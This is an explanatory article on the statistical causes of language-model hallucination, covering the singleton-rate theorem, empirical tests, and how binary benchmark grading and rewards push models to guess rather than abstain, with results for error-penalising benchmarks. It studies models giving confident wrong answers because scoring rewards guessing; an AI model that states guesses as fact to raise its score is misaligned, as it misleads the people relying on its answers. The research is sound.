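Applying the theorem to a real corpus requires the misclassification rate. For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues replace it with the singleton rate, which is easier to calculate. The singleton rate is the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the training data. Because it counts examples rather than people, if 200 people have one birthday mention each and eight celebrities have 100 each, the rate is 200 / 1,000 = 20%, even though 96% of the people appear only once.

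The idea comes from an estimator that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The share of observations that appear only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. In the example, the next birthday mention has about a 20% chance of being about someone not in the sample.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, connects this chance to classification. It assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The training process gets no information about the answers it hasn't seen, so the result would be the same if someone drew those answers after training had ended. On average, the classifier is then wrong half the time on the missing facts. Doubling its misclassification rate gives roughly the missing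 share, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Both versions of the paper illustrate the theorem with a simple claim: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The third term makes a large difference to this claim. With 364 wrong dates, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is:

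| Training examples | Third term | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none |

The theorem gives no information at this singleton rate when there are fewer than about 330,000 examples. If the claim is about birthdays alone, N counts only the birthday examples. The term allows for bad luck in the sample and may well be larger than necessary. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate. It memorises every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the source does, and otherwise guesses at random. For large samples, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on such facts.

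Kalai and Vempala had already proved a related theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which they presented at the computer science conference STOC in 2024. It did not cover questions or abstentions. Its allowance for sample size, about 0.06 for 10,000 examples at 99% confidence, is much smaller than the newer theorem's. But it also subtracts three times the ratio of true to false statements, divided by the permitted chance of failure. With one true date for every 364 false ones and a 1% chance of failure, this term is 0.82, which would leave no bound for a singleton rate of 20%, however large the sample. The newer theorem replaces this term with 2/364.

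### Errors from poor models

Some hallucinations concern things that do follow a pattern. The preprint's example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The rule is simple, but a language model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and reliably counted one D. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the errors came from the model and not from missing data.

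The main theorem also implies that if even the best classifier in a family of models makes many mistakes, every calibrated model in that family must generate errors. An old trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is an extreme case. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with "his mind". It predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it gives both sentences the same completions and is wrong at least half the time on average.

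Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as publishers' sites, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so few of them should be singletons. The singleton rate alone would therefore not have predicted that language models so often make them up, which is one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues reply that the singleton theorem gives only a minimum, and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but they do not measure how much of the error it explains.

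Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, explain more precisely how limited memory could produce such errors. In their setting, a model has seen every true fact, anything else counts as false, and the model must tell the two apart with limited storage. When true facts are rare among plausible claims, accepting all the true facts and only a share ε of the false claims takes at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, or about 6.6 bits when ε is 1%. Each further tenfold reduction in ε raises the minimum by another 3.3 bits per fact.

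A model with limited storage best minimizes the usual logarithmic loss by giving some false claims the same high confidence as true ones. Guo and Li found this tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in pretrained language models fine-tuned on real ISBNs (book identification numbers). Their result doesn't depend on unseen facts or on the kind of calibration that Kalai and colleagues assume, so it could apply to references that appear many times in the training text.

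### An empirical test

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which *PNAS* published in February 2026, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate (their "monofact rate") and miscalibration. Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, each with two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They set the singleton rate by changing how often records repeated, then counted how many of 10,000 generated records were false.

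The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% with no singletons to about 50% when every record was a singleton. This supports the predicted direction, but 50% is far below the 100% expected under the simple claim. Miscalibration, which the theorem subtracts from the singleton rate, rose along with that rate. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality itself, because the exact coefficients varied with the model and the data.

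They also deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples, which leaves the original singleton rate unchanged. In some bigram tests, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate. They then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed near its earlier level, but it kept improving in a model trained without the repeats.

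The theory does not explain why the timing of repetition mattered. Late repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to today's chatbots, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages had little effect on any of the four models. All four are tiny by current standards, and the facts were far more regular than ordinary text.

The *Nature* paper cites the study as largely confirming the link, but the study is not a fully independent check. *PNAS* lists the study's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which matches Kalai and Vempala, and Miao and Kearns thank both for discussions.

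### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The theorems apply to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate. As a counterexample, they give a system that answers what it can with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

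One of the papers they dispute is *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which proves that no language model can learn every computable function and concludes that a model used as a general problem solver will always hallucinate somewhere. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true function as a hallucination, so "I don't know" is a failure whenever an answer exists. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes the middle position that errors can't be eliminated but can become too rare to matter.

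In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) accepts that a system can avoid every false answer by abstaining, and studies how many questions it can still answer. For any formal theory to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies, no program that always gives a response can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all other statements. This is a worst-case mathematical limit, and it gives no estimate of how often a chatbot gets birthdays wrong.

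In a different challenge, Das and Srivastava (2026), writing in *Innovation*, use the framework of the earlier Kalai–Vempala theorem to prove that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. Any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly give some to false ones. The database system avoids this by never going beyond what it has stored. Its calculator avoids it because one of the framework's assumptions, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, doesn't hold for a calculator, which can compute whether a sum it has never seen is correct.

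Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to that assumption because it would mean a model can state almost nothing that is both new and true. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If half the statements a model draws from the frontier are true, it should make one discovery for each hallucination there. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, and the models consistently made more correct discoveries when the training data contained more singletons. Removing rare facts to reduce hallucination could therefore also reduce scientific discoveries.

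This criticism also applies to the 2025 singleton theorem, which treats unseen answers as random too. It does not affect the main theorem, in which any pattern that helps a model recognise true statements lowers the misclassification rate and therefore the bound.

Guo and Li show that when a model with limited memory accepts or rejects claims by a confidence cut-off, a stricter cut-off reduces false answers but makes the model refuse more questions it could have answered correctly. Looking facts up in an external source avoids this trade-off, because the model no longer has to store them.

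## Why tests that reward guessing sustain hallucination

Post-training reduces hallucination but has not ended it. On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each model gave a different wrong answer, one of which was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues blame how models are scored. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by benchmark results, and most benchmarks give more credit for a correct guess than for "I don't know".

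### Why abstaining never pays

Binary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstention included. Let q be the probability, by the model's own estimate, that its best answer is right. The proof that it should answer takes two lines:

- The expected score is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q for answering and 0 for abstaining.
- Some answer must be right, so the best one has q > 0, and answering scores higher.

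The advantage of guessing can be tiny. On a test that doesn't deduct points for errors, a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so guessing 1,000 unknown birthdays adds about 3 points to the score and about 997 false statements to the output. The same number of guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions adds about 250 points.

Web search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note in the preprint that when a search finds no clear answer, guessing still scores better than abstaining. Reinforcement learning creates the same incentive if it gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, because the policy with the highest expected reward then never abstains.

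### A review of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards to see how common binary grading is. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two are for SWE-bench, a set of software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions. Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", including multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, mathematics problems and a test of following instructions.

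The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale, but even it gives little credit for abstaining. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an abstention can score lower than a hallucination.

Several of the benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. HLE also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. This does not measure hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

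Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their prominence. The full HELM collection has hundreds of tests, and some reward uncertainty. In BBQ, a test of social bias, "unknown" is often the right answer. But developers mostly advertise results on the famous tests. Google, for example, reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

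### From a threshold to a penalty

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, answering scores q − (1 − q)L on average. This is above zero when q is greater than L / (1 + L), which is the confidence threshold t. Solving for L gives

L = t / (1 − t)

For a confidence threshold of 75%, the penalty for an error must be 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain.

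The preprint misprints this penalty as 2. With a penalty of 2, the break-even point would be two-thirds, so the model that is 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, even though its confidence is below the stated threshold. The preprint's other examples, penalties of 1 and 9 for thresholds of 50% and 90%, are correct. A threshold of zero is ordinary binary grading.

The *Nature* version also uses an equivalent scale that gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. This scale is easier to explain to a test-taker. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, it makes sense for them to answer only when they are more than 75% sure.

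### Open rubrics

Hallucination researchers have used error penalties before, but mostly without stating them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which put the scoring rule in the question. A prompt might add that correct answers receive 1 point and incorrect ones −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If the test measures ordinary accuracy, the prompt would include an instruction to make a best guess.

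One reason to state the rule is that no single penalty suits every use. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity of an elevator. If the penalty is hidden, a higher one favors models that abstain more often, and developers are unlikely to agree on the right level. If the penalty is stated, one model can score best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. The chosen thresholds can then be somewhat arbitrary without making the test unfair.

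Kalai and colleagues want open rubrics in existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and not just in new hallucination tests. The preprint contrasts hallucination with the habit some chatbots had of starting replies with "Certainly". A single new test could fix that habit, because dropping the word hardly affects a model's other scores. But a model that abstains to do well on a hallucination test scores lower on nearly every major benchmark. Stanford's 2025 AI Index had already reported that hallucination benchmarks were struggling to gain wide adoption.

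### The SimpleQA experiments

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule changes the case for adopting a method that reduces hallucination. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In this method, a model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

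The table shows each model's results with and without this mitigation. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a penalty.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Wrong answers, ordinary prompt | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
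| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For three of the four models, the mitigation removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, it raised every score, including those with penalties of 3 and 9. Without it, all four models scored below zero at these higher penalties, worse than if they had abstained on every question, even though the prompt stated the scoring rule.

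A second comparison used two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions:

| Prompt | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Ordinary | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it makes almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. A penalty of only 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini also scores higher when the prompt tells both models to guess, so its accuracy was lower because it abstained, not because it knew less. Kalai and colleagues published an earlier comparison with the same pattern on OpenAI's website in September 2025. In that comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75%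 wrong.

### What the experiments leave untested

The main experiment tested one mitigation on one benchmark, SimpleQA. The mitigation depends on whether two answers agree, which is easy to check here because the answers are short. Agreement between two software patches or two biographies would be harder to check.

The zero-penalty prompt forbids abstention, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the agreement check with a step that picks the better of two answers. The gains of 0.01 to 0.02 in the zero-penalty column therefore come from a different procedure, which does not reduce hallucination by abstaining.

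The penalty also seems to matter more than announcing it. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 to the ordinary answers without announcing it, the mitigation still raised every score, from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5. Announcing the penalty mainly helped the unmodified models, which could then adjust when they abstained. Grok 4's score without the mitigation rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

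These experiments show that a different scoring rule would rank existing models differently, but nobody trained a model on the new scoring. The claim that developers would respond by building models that hallucinate less rests on an argument about incentives, not on a measurement. It is plausible, since developers compete on benchmark scores. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so accuracy does not determine every release decision.

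### Objections to the proposal

People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a model could learn to follow stated thresholds in tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. They add that such tests, with a suitable penalty for each question, could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. But someone would have to assess the harms to set those penalties. Open rubrics, which state the rule, avoid this problem by testing a narrower skill.

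Another objection is commercial, since people may prefer a chatbot that always answers, and GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. Open rubrics don't require a product to abstain that often, because they don't set the threshold, and they reward guessing when it is zero. Some evidence also suggests that professionals care about errors. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes preference studies by the legal AI company Harvey in which experts named hallucinations as a primary factor in choosing between two otherwise comprehensive responses. These studies don't settle what ordinary chatbot users prefer, or whether people would rather have a doubtful answer than no answer.

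Error penalties are an old idea, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition in 1970, and India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt and changing the mainstream benchmarks. In the preprint, they credit one earlier group with putting explicit penalties into prompts, so the benchmark change is the more distinctive part of their proposal.

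Scoring every response as right, wrong or abstained is also crude. It has no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912, but check", which may be the most useful reply. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that three categories are better than two.

### Scoring and error rates by late 2026

Some influential tests now penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built on the preprint's argument in *AA-Omniscience*, an Artificial Analysis benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for an abstention or a partly correct answer, and the overall score runs from −100 to 100. The researchers tell the model in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they do not state the penalty, so it is only partly an open rubric.

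When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, a share the benchmark calls the hallucination rate. It was wrong on about 49% of all questions, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, getting 36% right and about 31% wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggested that a later version might reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 33%.

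The benchmark soon counted towards a headline score, as Kalai and colleagues had wanted. Version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index added AA-Omniscience and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the ten benchmarks in the review, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The title suggests that the old tests had become too easy, so the change was not simply a response to the argument about guessing.

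In version 5.0.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. This is enough to discourage wild guesses. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that the model gets wrong rather than skips. A model that gets 50% of the questions right, gets 10% wrong and abstains on the other 40% has a rate of 10/50 = 20%, so it scores 10 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.8 = 9 index points. If it guesses on a quarter of the questions it had skipped, its score rises only if at least about 60% of those guesses are right. But the index gives another 10% to HLE-Diamond, a revised version of HLE that still grades answers as right or wrong.

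Anthropic uses a similar net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, in its models' system cards. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions, the model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%. That leaves 27% wrong and a net score of about 33. Using a net score does not guarantee that each new model abstains more. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score.

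The best net score on the original AA-Omniscience questions rose from 4.8 to 44, achieved by GPT-6 Astra, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Much of the progress came from answering more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67% accuracy and a net score of 43, so it was wrong on about 24% of the questions. It made fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it gave a wrong answer to about 73% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 49% for the older model. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, similarly ranked first on net score but fifteenth on avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

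In October 2026 the firm replaced the question set with 3,000 questions, after removing those that had become too easy. The results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard show how differently the leading models handle uncertainty:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |
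| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published scores and hallucination rates. Fable 5.1 would rank first on accuracy alone, but Carbon ranks first when errors count against the score. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it didn't fully answer about half or more of the questions. A low hallucination rate is therefore not enough to make a model useful. On the older question set, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

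Developers can also reward abstention directly in training. The preprint cites *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025), on training models to reason about their uncertainty. The formula for L applies unchanged when the training reward includes an error penalty. If a model gets −3 for a wrong answer, 0 for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, it does better on average by answering only when its confidence is above 75%. Readers can't tell from leaderboards which models had such training, so they can't use the differences between Carbon and Fable 5.1 to work out how much of the change came from new rewards and how much from new benchmarks.
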